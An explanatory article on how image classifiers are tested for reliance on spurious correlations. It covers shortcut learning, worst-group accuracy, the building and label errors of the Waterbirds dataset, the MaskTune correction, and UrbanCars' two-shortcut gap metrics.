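# Waterbirds, UrbanCars and MaskTune: how image classifiers are tested for spurious correlations

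## What is a spurious correlation in image classification, and how is reliance on it measured?

Image classification is the task of giving a picture a label, such as "cow" or "truck". A neural network learns to do this from a training set of pictures that people have already labelled, by adjusting its parameters until its predictions match the labels. The network can use anything in the pictures that correlates with the labels, including things that have nothing to do with the object.

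Cows are the usual example of a spurious correlation, because people mostly photograph them on grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports how Clarifai, a commercial image tagger, labelled three cow photographs. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the top tags included "cow" and "pasture", both at 0.99 confidence. For cows on a beach, the top five were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The top tags for the third picture, also by the water, included "mammal" but not "cow".

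Three pictures are weak evidence, so Beery and colleagues also measured the effect with camera traps, which are cameras fixed at one spot in the wild. The background hardly changes from one picture to the next. A classifier trained on pictures from ten locations misclassified 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from nine other locations in the same region. Cropping every picture to a box around the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. Lighting and camera type also differ between locations, so the background probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

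The link between grass and the label "cow" is a *spurious correlation* because it holds in the training data but not in general. The part of the image that defines the label, here the animal itself, is the *core feature*. Grass becomes a *shortcut* once a model uses it to predict "cow". Not every model trained on a dataset with a spurious correlation will use it as a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, apply "shortcut" to the whole decision rule ("if grass, then cow"), while much of the later literature applies it to the cue (grass).

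This problem goes unnoticed in testing because researchers normally make a test set by randomly splitting off part of the same collection, so the cows in it stand on grass too. To illustrate this, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures laid out the same way, but when the shapes switched corners, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned their positions and ignored what they looked like. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, position, number of white pixels), and no test on similar pictures can show which one the network learned.

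### Why ordinary training picks up shortcuts

The standard way to train a classifier is *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. Take n training images x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, a model f with adjustable parameters θ, and a loss ℓ, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. ERM looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

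The training loss weights every image equally and doesn't depend on why a prediction is right. If 95% of the cows in the training images stand on grass, detecting grass removes most of the loss on cows.

This is only part of the explanation. Grass predicts the right label 95% of the time, but the cow itself would predict it nearly always, so a model that perfectly minimised the average loss, with plenty of data, should rely on the cow. The other part is that networks learn some cues more easily than others.

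*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested this with images that had a handwritten digit on top and a photograph of a vehicle below. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to get every label right. The trained networks used only the digit. Shuffling the digits between images reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles had essentially no effect. On purely synthetic data, networks still relied on the simple cue even when it predicted the label less well than the complicated ones.

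*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to real photographs than these extreme constructions do. It separates *predictivity*, how reliably a cue indicates the label, from *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. Size in the image is one source of availability. Given a coloured circle and a coloured square, a network relied more on the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. The researchers then trained networks on photographs of birds in front of land or water, holding the bird's predictivity at 99% and varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures with mismatched birds and backgrounds fell far more than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour recovered some of that accuracy, so the size of backgrounds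 seems to be a good part of the problem.

There is also a matter of timing. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, split a network's output into components that training fits at different speeds. In their idealised setting, the error left in component i after training time t shrinks in proportion to

$$e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$$

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is a number that depends on the network and the data. A large λ means fast learning. When most training images share a shortcut, the components that carry it have the largest λ, and they keep more influence on the output even after training has converged. On bird photographs, the fast components drew on the background.

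The theory is less settled than the experiments. Hermann and colleagues prove that linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps of practical ones, have no bias towards available cues. Lim and colleagues find that even linear networks favour the majority's cue. The two results rest on different assumptions. Hermann and colleagues' proof assumes that the images within each cluster are nearly identical, while Lim and colleagues trace the lasting influence of shortcuts to the variation within clusters that this assumption leaves out.

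Would more data help? Sometimes. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule costs L bits to write down, once, and then D extra bits for every image on account of its imperfect predictions, so with N images the total is L + N·D. A background rule has a small L and a larger D. An object rule has a large L and a smaller D. Setting the two totals equal shows that the background rule is the cheaper one as long as

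$$N < \frac{L_{\text{object}} - L_{\text{background}}}{D_{\text{background}} - D_{\text{object}}}$$

Above that dataset size, the object rule is preferred to the background rule. More exceptions in the data, such as cows on beaches, raise the background rule's D, so the switch happens at a smaller dataset size. In experiments with coloured digits, the dataset sizes at which networks switched cues had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes.

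By the same argument, collecting more pictures of the same kind won't always stop a network from relying on a spurious cue. Suppose the images contain a complicated cue that predicts the training labels better than the core feature does, but only in the places where the photographs come from. With enough data, the network switches from using the object to using that cue. Marty and colleagues also observed this, using small watermark patterns as the cue.

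### Groups and worst-group accuracy

To measure reliance on a shortcut, researchers divide the images into groups. A *group* is the set of all images that share one combination of label and shortcut value, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Someone has to annotate each image with its group, and these annotations are called *group labels*. Correction methods differ in whether they need group labels for training, only for validation, or not at all, but scoring a model by group always requires them.

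Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) set up the Waterbirds dataset this way in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, with waterbirds and landbirds each shown on both water and land. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) uses the same four groups.

Write Acc(g) for the share of test images in group g that the model f labels correctly. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of these:

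$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g}\ \text{Acc}(g), \qquad \text{Acc}(g) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

Here n_g is the number of test images in the group, and the bracketed term is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. *In-distribution accuracy* is the average over groups, with each group weighted by its share π_g of the training set:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}(f) = \sum_{g} \pi_g\, \text{Acc}(g)$$

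The weights matter because test sets built for this purpose often contain far more of the rare groups than the training set does. A plain average over such a test set would not show how well the model does on data like its training data.

A training set might contain 1,000 images, half of cows and half of camels. In 950 of them, the background matches the label, with cows on grass and camels on sand. Classifier A uses only the background, while classifier B uses only the animal and is right 90% of the time on either background.

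| Group | Training images | A: background only | B: animal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Cow on sand | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Camel on sand | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Camel on grass | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| **In-distribution accuracy** | | **95%** | **90%** |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | **0%** | **90%** |

Classifier A has never learned anything about cows, and it wins by five points on the usual score.

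Real networks fall somewhere in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds with ERM and got 97.3% in-distribution accuracy but 60.0% worst-group accuracy. The same network had 100% training accuracy in every group, including the rare ones, so checking training accuracy by group would not have revealed the problem. The network had fitted the exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new ones.

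A large difference in score between two groups with the same label but different backgrounds suggests that the classifier relies on the background. A low worst-group score alone does not quite prove that it uses a shortcut, because a group can also score badly if its objects are hard to recognise or it has few training examples. UrbanCars, a later dataset with two shortcuts, bases its scores on similar differences.

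### Pretrained networks, heatmaps and model selection

Most of the experiments on these datasets start from a *pretrained ResNet-50*, a widely used 50-layer image network that has already learned to classify a large general collection, usually the roughly one million photographs of ImageNet. Researchers then *fine-tune* it, meaning they continue training from those weights on the new task. Pretraining gives the network features for both animals and scenery, and Marty and colleagues suggest that this should let it learn complicated cues from less data. But the network with 60.0% worst-group accuracy was a pretrained ResNet-50, so pretraining does not remove the problem.

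A *heatmap* shows how much each region of an image contributed to a model's prediction. One way to make a heatmap is to compute how strongly a small change to each pixel would change the loss, and to show pixels with a larger effect as brighter. If the bright area lies on the grass, the model is probably using the grass. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues found an example in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When a ResNet-50 predicted "carton", its heatmaps were bright over the watermark.

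A bright patch on a heatmap suggests that a network relies on a watermark but doesn't prove it, so Li and colleagues pasted a similar watermark over every picture in ImageNet's validation set. The network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and its accuracy on actual cartons rose by 40 percentage points. These changes confirmed that the network relied on the watermark. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports that when a class has few training images, shortcuts can dominate its class activation maps, a common type of heatmap.

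*Model selection* is the choice of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and of when to stop training. Researchers compare candidates on a validation set of images kept out of training. If those images have group labels, researchers can pick the candidate with the best worst-group accuracy. Without group labels, they have to use average accuracy, and if the validation images have the same 95-to-5 split as the training images, they will pick classifier A over classifier B. They may therefore discard a good model that a method for correcting shortcuts produced during training.

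*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports that at one stage of training on Waterbirds, accuracy on the mismatched birds kept rising while accuracy on the much more numerous matched birds fell for several epochs (passes through the training data), which lowered average accuracy. A rule that stops training when average validation accuracy falls would stop while accuracy on the mismatched birds was still improving.

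They also measure this loss with a ratio they call the price of unawareness. It is the best worst-group test accuracy among all the settings tried, divided by the worst-group test accuracy of the setting with the highest average validation accuracy. A value of 1 means that nothing was lost. On Waterbirds, three correction methods scored between 1.32 and 1.53. ERM scored 1.03, but the selected ERM model had a worst-group accuracy of only 45%, and no other ERM setting did much better. Because the ratio uses the best score on the test set itself, selecting settings with real validation labels would probably recover somewhat less accuracy than it suggests.

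Model selection is difficult even with group labels, because a group may have very few validation images. In a validation set of 200 images with the proportions of the cow and camel example, five show a cow on sand, so one more correct answer in that group raises its accuracy by 20 points. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem on Waterbirds by giving the validation set equal numbers of each type of bird on land and on water, but they warn that in practice a validation set would usually be as skewed as the training data.

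## How was Waterbirds built, and what does it test?

With camera-trap pictures, researchers cannot separate the effect of the background from the effects of lighting and camera type. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem by making each Waterbirds image from two photographs, cutting a bird out of one and pasting it onto a scene from the other. The classifier has to decide whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and the researchers control how often the scene matches the bird.

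### Construction

The birds come from CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph comes with a species name and a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the bird. Sagawa and colleagues define waterbirds as seabirds (albatrosses, auklets, cormorants, frigatebirds, fulmars, gulls, jaegers, kittiwakes, pelicans, puffins and terns) and waterfowl (gadwalls, grebes, mallards, mergansers, guillemots and Pacific loons). Every other species is a landbird. The label depends only on the species, so a gull shown in a bamboo forest is still labeled a waterbird.

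The backgrounds in Waterbirds come from Places, a large collection of scene photographs. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The remaining 5% of each class appear on the other background, so some gulls are shown in a forest.

Waterbirds has 4,795 training images in four groups of very unequal size. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) list the size of each group in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*.

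| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 11.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 11.1% |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images. Land predicts the type of bird better than water does, because there are more than three times as many landbirds as waterbirds. A landbird appears in 98.4% of the training images with a land background, while a waterbird appears in 85.2% of those with a water background. Classifiers are usually least accurate on images of waterbirds on land, because these birds belong to the rarer class and the background almost always goes with the other class.

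Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's official split between training and test photographs and set aside a random 20% of the training photographs for validation. In the validation and test sets, half of each class is on land and half on water. They could balance these sets because they were making the images themselves and could produce as many examples of a rare combination as they had birds for.

The balance makes the worst-group score much less noisy. If a model's true accuracy on a group is p and the group has n test images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

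$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The test set contains 642 waterbirds on land, so a measured accuracy of 60% on that group has a standard error of about two points. With the training set's proportions, it would contain only about 64, and the standard error would be six points. The validation set has about 133, so anyone who picks a model by its worst-group validation accuracy is relying on a figure with a standard error of about four points.

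The balanced validation set helps methods that do without group labels. A classifier that used only the background would score 50% on it, so researchers who ignore the group labels and pick the settings with the best overall validation accuracy will tend to choose models that use the bird. This would not happen with a validation set as skewed as the training set. A claim that a method needs no group labels for validation is therefore weaker if the method was tuned on the standard validation set without reweighting.

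### Two ways to average

Sagawa and colleagues report in-distribution average accuracy, which weights each group's accuracy by its share of the training data instead of counting every test image equally.

The difference is large. Take a model that gets 99% of landbirds on land right, 80% of landbirds on water, 95% of waterbirds on water and 60% of waterbirds on land. Its plain average over the test set is

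$$0.389 \cdot 99 + 0.389 \cdot 80 + 0.111 \cdot 95 + 0.111 \cdot 60 \approx 86.8$$

and its average with training shares is

$$0.730 \cdot 99 + 0.038 \cdot 80 + 0.220 \cdot 95 + 0.012 \cdot 60 \approx 96.9$$

These accuracies are made up, but published results show about the same difference. Sagawa and colleagues report a reweighted average of 97.3% for an ERM model with 60.0% worst-group accuracy. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) counts every test image equally and reports an average of 87% for an ERM model that also gets 60% on the smallest group. The two models come from different training runs, so weighting may not account for the whole ten points, but it easily could. Anyone who compared the two averages directly would wrongly conclude that one model was much worse.

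The reweighted average also changes little when accuracy falls on waterbirds on land, the group that Waterbirds is meant to test. If accuracy on that group falls by ten points, the reweighted average falls by about 0.1 points and the plain average by 1.1.

### What the design isolates

Waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the same kinds of bird and differ in little besides the background, so comparing a model's accuracy on the two groups tests the effect of the background more cleanly than ordinary photographs allow. Sagawa and colleagues also released the scripts that build the dataset, so other researchers can change the backgrounds or the group sizes.

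The worst-group score alone is a less direct measure of how much a classifier relies on the background. Waterbirds on land would probably be a hard group even if backgrounds were assigned at random, because waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training set.

Waterbirds was designed with only one shortcut, the background, which has only two values. It therefore cannot show whether a model that stops using the background has switched to some other cue. The background is also outside the object, so a mask can separate it from the bird. By contrast, in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces that Sagawa and colleagues used alongside Waterbirds, the label is hair colour and the correlated attribute is gender, which shows in the face itself. Waterbirds images are also collages, so the light on the bird may not match the light in the scene.

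It is also debatable whether a good classifier should ignore the background. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) points out that people use context to recognise objects. A distant bird over the open ocean is probably a seabird. Worst-group accuracy penalises a model when relying on context causes mistakes on mismatched images, which make up half of the Waterbirds test set.

### Extra birds and wrong labels

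Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, who developed the correction method MaskTune, found two defects in the dataset itself.

Some of the Places photographs already had birds in them, so pasting in another produced images with two or more birds. An image labelled "landbird" could also contain a waterbird, making either answer defensible. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed these images by hand.

The other defect is that some landbirds were labeled "waterbird", an error attributed to similar species names. Jo and colleagues identify three species: Western Wood-Pewee, Eastern Towhee and Western Meadowlark. None of them is a waterbird. A script probably searched the species names for "tern", a type of waterbird, and found those letters in "Western" and "Eastern".

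These errors are concentrated in the smaller class. CUB has about 29 test photographs per species, so the three species supply roughly 87 of the 1,284 test "waterbirds", or 7%. About 44 of those 87 are in the group of 642 waterbirds on land. A model that correctly recognised every bird would score only about 93% on that group, because its answers on the towhees and meadowlarks wouldn't match the labels. A network can score higher by learning the same errors from the training set, such as labelling meadowlarks "waterbirds".

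The version with both defects fixed is called corrected Waterbirds. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% for ERM on this version, with a spread of 1.3 points. They describe this as an increase from the original paper's 60% "after addressing the two issues".

### Did the correction cause the increase?

An increase of 20.8 points on 642 test images is far too large to be sampling noise. But the two models being compared come from different research groups, and the *MaskTune* paper contains no ERM run on the uncorrected dataset. It also gives the learning rate and number of epochs for CelebA but not for Waterbirds. The increase could therefore come from the data, the training set-up, or both.

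The new test labels can explain only a limited difference in accuracy. A network with 60% accuracy on waterbirds on land gets about 385 of the 642 images right. If all 44 mislabelled birds in the group were among its mistakes, removing them would leave 385 correct answers out of 598, or 64%. Relabelling the test set therefore adds at most four to five points for such a network.

Removing images with extra birds is unlikely to account for the rest of the increase. To raise accuracy from 64% to 80.8%, about 120 of the remaining 598 images would have to be removed, and the network would have to have misclassified all of them. About one in five of the forest scenes would need to contain a stray bird, which seems implausible, though the paper doesn't say how many images were removed.

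The arithmetic doesn't cover the effect of training on cleaner data. By the same estimate, about 70 of the 1,113 training images labeled "waterbird" showed landbirds, including three or four of the 56 on land backgrounds. Fixing these errors should help a network learn what a waterbird looks like, but it is hard to say by how much.

The training set-up, however, can easily produce differences this large. The table lists ERM scores from several papers, all but the last on the ordinary dataset.

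| Source | Set-up | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | One epoch | 6.7% | 93.8% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | 300 epochs, standard settings | 60.0% | 97.3% |
| Lokhande and colleagues | Chosen by average, then smallest-group accuracy | 60% | 87% (plain) |
| Jo and colleagues | ERM baseline | 62.6% | 97.3% |
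| Sagawa and colleagues | Penalty and stopping point tuned on validation data | 63.7% | 97.0% |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Pretrained ResNet-50 | 76.8% | 98.1% |
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues | Corrected Waterbirds | 80.8% | 94.0% |

The original paper alone reports four ERM scores, from 6.7% to 63.7%, all for a pretrained ResNet-50 on the same images. The four models' average accuracies differ by less than four points. Later papers cite one of the four scores, 60%, as the ERM result.

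Much of the difference comes from how closely the network fits the training set. After one epoch, Sagawa and colleagues' network was only 7.1% accurate on its worst training group, so it had hardly begun to learn the exceptions. After 300 epochs, it had fitted every training image, and some of what it had learned about the exceptions carried over to new birds. The strong penalty kept the network from fitting every image, and with ERM it fitted the rare ones worst because they contribute so little to the average loss. Accuracy on the worst training group was 35.7%. With ERM on Waterbirds, early stopping and penalties, which are standard ways to make a model generalise better, greatly reduced accuracy on the worst group.

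*ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024), a paper about inferring groups from heatmaps, reports the highest score on the uncorrected data. Its ERM baseline reached 76.8%, only four points below the score on corrected Waterbirds. The baseline used the same type of network as the 60.0% run and no group labels in training.

The choice of optimiser, the procedure that updates the network's weights, may matter too. Kim, Lim and Song (2022), in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, trained a network with ASAM, which looks for weights where small changes don't increase the loss much. ASAM still works on the average loss and uses no group labels. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds was 72.4%, compared with 63.7% for the ERM baseline. Kim and colleagues took that baseline from earlier papers, and both its average and its worst-group scores match Sagawa and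 colleagues' tuned model to the decimal. This reuse makes the ERM baseline seem better established than it is, because several tables can repeat a single experiment. It also means that some of the nine-point difference between ERM and ASAM may come from other training details.

The average accuracy on corrected Waterbirds is another reason for caution. Cleaner data should raise the average, but 94.0% is about three points below the usual ERM figure. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues don't specify whether they reweighted the average. If they didn't, the two figures are not comparable. If they did, their network made a different trade-off between common and rare groups than the network it is meant to be compared with.

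They also ran Group DRO, which uses group labels to train on whichever group currently has the highest loss. On corrected Waterbirds it reached 89.3%, with a spread of 3.1 points. Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4% for Group DRO on the uncorrected images. If the correction made the worst group 20 points easier, it would be odd for Group DRO not to gain at all, even though it had less room to improve.

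Most of the increase from 60% to 80.8% therefore probably comes from differences in training, and a smaller part from the correction. Training ERM several times on each version with the same settings and comparing the worst-group scores could settle the question with little compute. Until then, researchers should measure a method's improvement on corrected Waterbirds against an ERM model trained in the same way on the same version, because a comparison with the old 60% would credit the method with about 20 points that plain ERM also gains.

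### Changing the species within a group

Jo and colleagues examine the label errors with better controls, though not for ERM. They were also interested in the variety of species within each group, which the four group labels don't capture. "Waterbird on land" includes species as different as mallards and albatrosses, and the 56 training images are a small sample of that variety. A model might do well on this group in testing only because the test set has the same mix of species as the training set.

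They therefore built a shifted version of Waterbirds. In its training set, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes. In its test set, they are all seabirds, such as gulls and pelicans. Guillemots, which the original paper lists as waterfowl, count as seabirds here. The other three groups keep their usual species. To do well, a model has to recognise a seabird in a forest after seeing seabirds only on water during training.

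The shifted version should be harder than ordinary Waterbirds, and for some methods it clearly was. LISA, which trains on blends of images, had a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% on ordinary Waterbirds and 79.1% on the shifted version. PDE, which starts with a small balanced set and gradually adds the rest of the data, fell from 90.3% to 84.4%. But Group DRO seemed to improve, from 90.6% to 91.7%.

The mislabelled species explain this odd result. A test group of only seabirds contains no towhees or meadowlarks, so the change of species made the test harder but also removed those label errors. Jo and colleagues then corrected the labels in the ordinary dataset and ran Group DRO again. Its worst-group accuracy was now 94.1%, which meant that the change of species had lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points and the label errors had made this loss look like a gain. The drops for LISA and PDE are probably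 too small, because their scores on the ordinary dataset still include the errors.

Jo and colleagues' own method follows the same pattern. It extends Group DRO by training on slightly altered versions of the images. For each image, it takes the network's internal representation just before the final layer and moves it a short distance in the direction that increases the loss. The maximum distance for group g is

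$$\epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

where n_g is the number of training images in the group and ε is a setting that the researchers tune. With the ordinary group sizes, this allows waterbirds on land to move about eight times as far as landbirds on land, since a small group is more likely to be a poor sample of its kind. The method scored 90.8% on the ordinary dataset, 95.1% with corrected labels and 93.7% with the change of species. It lost 1.4 points to the change, compared with Group DRO's 2.4, so it does seem to cope better with unfamiliar species.

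Correcting the labels raised the scores of these two methods by 3.5 and 4.3 points, which is consistent with the estimate that the three species make up about 7% of the test waterbirds. Jo and colleagues describe correcting labels but not removing images with extra birds, so their version differs from that of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues. This may partly explain why Group DRO scored 94.1% on one and 89.3% on the other, although the second score also has a wide spread. On the uncorrected dataset, the five methods in Jo and colleagues' comparison that train with group labels all score between 89.2% and 90.8%. That 1.6-point range is less than half of either gain from correcting the labels.

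## How does UrbanCars add a second shortcut?

Li and colleagues consider Waterbirds too easy a test because it has only one built-in shortcut, while ordinary photographs contain several cues that correlate with the label. One of their examples is COVID-19 diagnosis from chest X-rays, where models did much worse once researchers removed cues such as hospital tags. A model that stops using one of these cues may rely more on another.

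Some earlier datasets had several shortcuts. Li and colleagues object that those made from handwritten digits were unrealistic, and that researchers who used face photographs with many labelled attributes had not checked whether models learned those attributes as shortcuts. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars with two shortcuts that look more natural and can be controlled exactly. They also made ImageNet-W, a version of ImageNet's validation set with watermarks added, to test whether models use watermarks as a shortcut, which nobody deliberately put in ImageNet.

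### Construction

Each UrbanCars image shows a car in the centre, a scene behind it and a smaller object to its right. The classifier must label the car as an "urban car" or a "country car". The correct label depends only on the car's body type, so a sedan on a forest road is still an urban car.

| Layer | Source | Urban | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car (defines the label) | Stanford Cars | Sedans, hatchbacks and coupes, such as the Tesla Model S | Pickup trucks, vans and SUVs, such as the Ford F-150 |
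| Background | Places | Alley, crosswalk, downtown, gas station | Forest road, field road, desert road |
| Co-occurring object | LVIS | Fire hydrant, stop sign, parking meter, traffic light | Cow, horse, sheep |

Stanford Cars contains photographs of cars in 196 classes, mostly one for each model and year. LVIS contains everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. Li and colleagues used these outlines to cut out the cows and stop signs. They cut out the cars with MaskFormer, a network that divides a picture into objects.

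They also ran MaskFormer on the scenes and discarded any in which it found a person, a car or one of the co-occurring objects. Waterbirds had no such filter, so some of its images contain extra birds. A detector will miss a few objects, but unwanted objects should be much less common in UrbanCars.

At least one of the labels looks like a mistake. The Aston Martin V8 Vantage convertible is labelled a country car, although the coupe version and every other convertible are labelled urban. This affects only one of almost 70 country classes.

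The car fits in a square half the width of the image, and the object fits in a square a quarter the width of the image. The background therefore takes up more than two thirds of the image, and the object takes up at most a sixteenth.

Li and colleagues released the code that builds UrbanCars but not the finished images, because the Places photographs are under copyright. Research groups may therefore work with slightly different copies. When Alavi (2026) rebuilt the dataset in *Peel, Don't Whack*, MaskFormer found no car in 19 of the 10,000 car photographs, so he had to replace them.

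### Eight groups

The car, the background and the object can each be urban or country, which makes 2³ = 8 groups. The training set has 4,000 images of each type of car. Within each type, the background matches the car in 95% of the images, and so does the object. Li and colleagues made the two matches independent of each other, so the probabilities multiply:

| Which cues match the car? | Share of each class | Training images per class |
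|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% | 3,610 |
| Only the object | 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% | 190 |
| Only the background | 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% | 190 |
| Neither | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% | 10 |

The training set thus has only about ten urban cars on a country road next to a farm animal, and about ten country cars in a city next to something like a stop sign.

All eight groups are the same size in the validation and test sets. Li and colleagues report 500 images in each set, but 500 does not divide evenly by eight. Alavi used their code and got 500 images per class, or 125 per group, so each set probably contains 1,000 images.

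The two classes are also equally common in training, so a low group score cannot be due to one class being rare, which can be part of the cause on Waterbirds.

### Three gaps instead of one score

Li and colleagues argue that worst-group accuracy summarizes performance on UrbanCars poorly because it only captures the groups in which both cues are mismatched, so it cannot show which cue a model relies on. They therefore report in-distribution accuracy and three differences from it.

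Let A₀ be the accuracy on images where both cues match the car, A_bg the accuracy where only the background is mismatched, A_obj the accuracy where only the object is mismatched, and A_both the accuracy where both are. Each figure averages one group of urban cars and one group of country cars. In-distribution accuracy weights them by their training shares:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}} = 0.9025\,A_0 + 0.0475\,A_{\text{bg}} + 0.0475\,A_{\text{obj}} + 0.0025\,A_{\text{both}}$$

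The gaps are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{BG gap} &= A_{\text{bg}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{ID}} \\
\text{CoObj gap} &= A_{\text{obj}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{ID}} \\
\text{BG+CoObj gap} &= A_{\text{both}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}
\end{aligned}$$

A negative gap means that accuracy falls when the cue is mismatched. Four imaginary classifiers show what the gaps add:

| Classifier uses | In-distribution accuracy | BG gap | CoObj gap | BG+CoObj gap | Worst-group accuracy |
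|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the background | 95% | −95 | +5 | −95 | 0% |
| Only the object | 95% | +5 | −95 | −95 | 0% |
| Both cues, guessing when they disagree | 95% | −45 | −45 | −95 | 0% |
| Only the car, right 70% of the time | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% |

The first three classifiers have the same in-distribution accuracy and the same worst-group accuracy, and differ only in their background gap and object gap. The fourth has perfect gaps but is not a good classifier, so the gaps are of little use without the in-distribution accuracy.

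### How ordinary training scores

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on UrbanCars with ERM for up to 300 epochs and averaged the results of six runs. In-distribution accuracy was 97.6%, with a BG gap of −15.3 points, a CoObj gap of −11.2 and a BG+CoObj gap of −69.2. Adding each gap to the in-distribution accuracy gives the accuracies themselves:

$$\begin{aligned}
A_{\text{bg}} &= 97.6 - 15.3 = 82.3\% \\
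A_{\text{obj}} &= 97.6 - 11.2 = 86.4\% \\
A_{\text{both}} &= 97.6 - 69.2 = 28.4\%
\end{aligned}$$

The weighted average then implies that A₀ is about 99.2%. When both cues are mismatched, the network is much less accurate than chance, so its predictions usually follow the cues rather than the car. These errors barely affect in-distribution accuracy because such images make up 0.25% of the training set.

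The two single gaps add up to −26.5 points, far less than the −69.2 points for both cues together. A simple linear model that Alavi analyses suggests why. Each cue has a weight s, which counts for the right answer if the cue matches the car and against it if not. If only the background is mismatched, the model is right when

$$s_{\text{car}} + s_{\text{obj}} - s_{\text{bg}} > 0$$

and if both are mismatched, it is right when

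$$s_{\text{car}} - s_{\text{obj}} - s_{\text{bg}} > 0$$

When the object and the background point to different classes, they roughly cancel out, and even weak evidence from the car can determine the classifier's answer. The car has to outweigh both when they point to the same wrong class.

The weights also show how much harder it is to overcome two shortcuts than one. For logistic regression with unlimited data, a cue that matches the label with probability p gets the weight ln(p / (1 − p)), which is about 2.94 for p = 0.95. The cue from the car must therefore match the label more than 95% of the time to outweigh one such shortcut, and more than 99.7% of the time to outweigh two. A ResNet-50 is not a linear model, so these thresholds are only a guide, but the pattern fits the ERM scores well.

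### Why 28.4% is not the worst-group accuracy

The figure of 28.4% averages the results for urban cars with two country cues and country cars with two urban cues. The worst-group figure is the lower of these two results, so it could be anywhere from 0% to 28.4%.

Alavi reports both measures for his own ERM model, so the difference is visible there.

| ERM model | In-distribution | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched | Worst group |
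|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% | At most 28.4% |
| Alavi | 98.5% | 90.2% | 88.4% | 37.1% | 20.0% |

If one group scores 20.0% and the average is 37.1%, the other group must score about 54%. The classes are the same size and the cues are equally reliable for both, so something else makes one group much harder. Perhaps one type of car is harder to recognise, or one set of cues is easier to learn.

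The two measures are easy to confuse. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) lists a "worst-group accuracy" of 28.4% for ERM on UrbanCars, which is exactly 97.6 minus 69.2. Alavi's ERM model did almost nine points better on the same measure, but it would seem eight points worse to a reader who compared the 28.4% with his 20.0%, which uses the other measure.

Chakraborty and colleagues also test on versions of UrbanCars that count only one shortcut, merging the eight groups into four. The images with a mismatched background then include those that also have a mismatched object. If the test images keep their equal proportions, the ERM model of Li and colleagues would average about 55% on this larger set instead of 82.3%, solely because the images are grouped differently.

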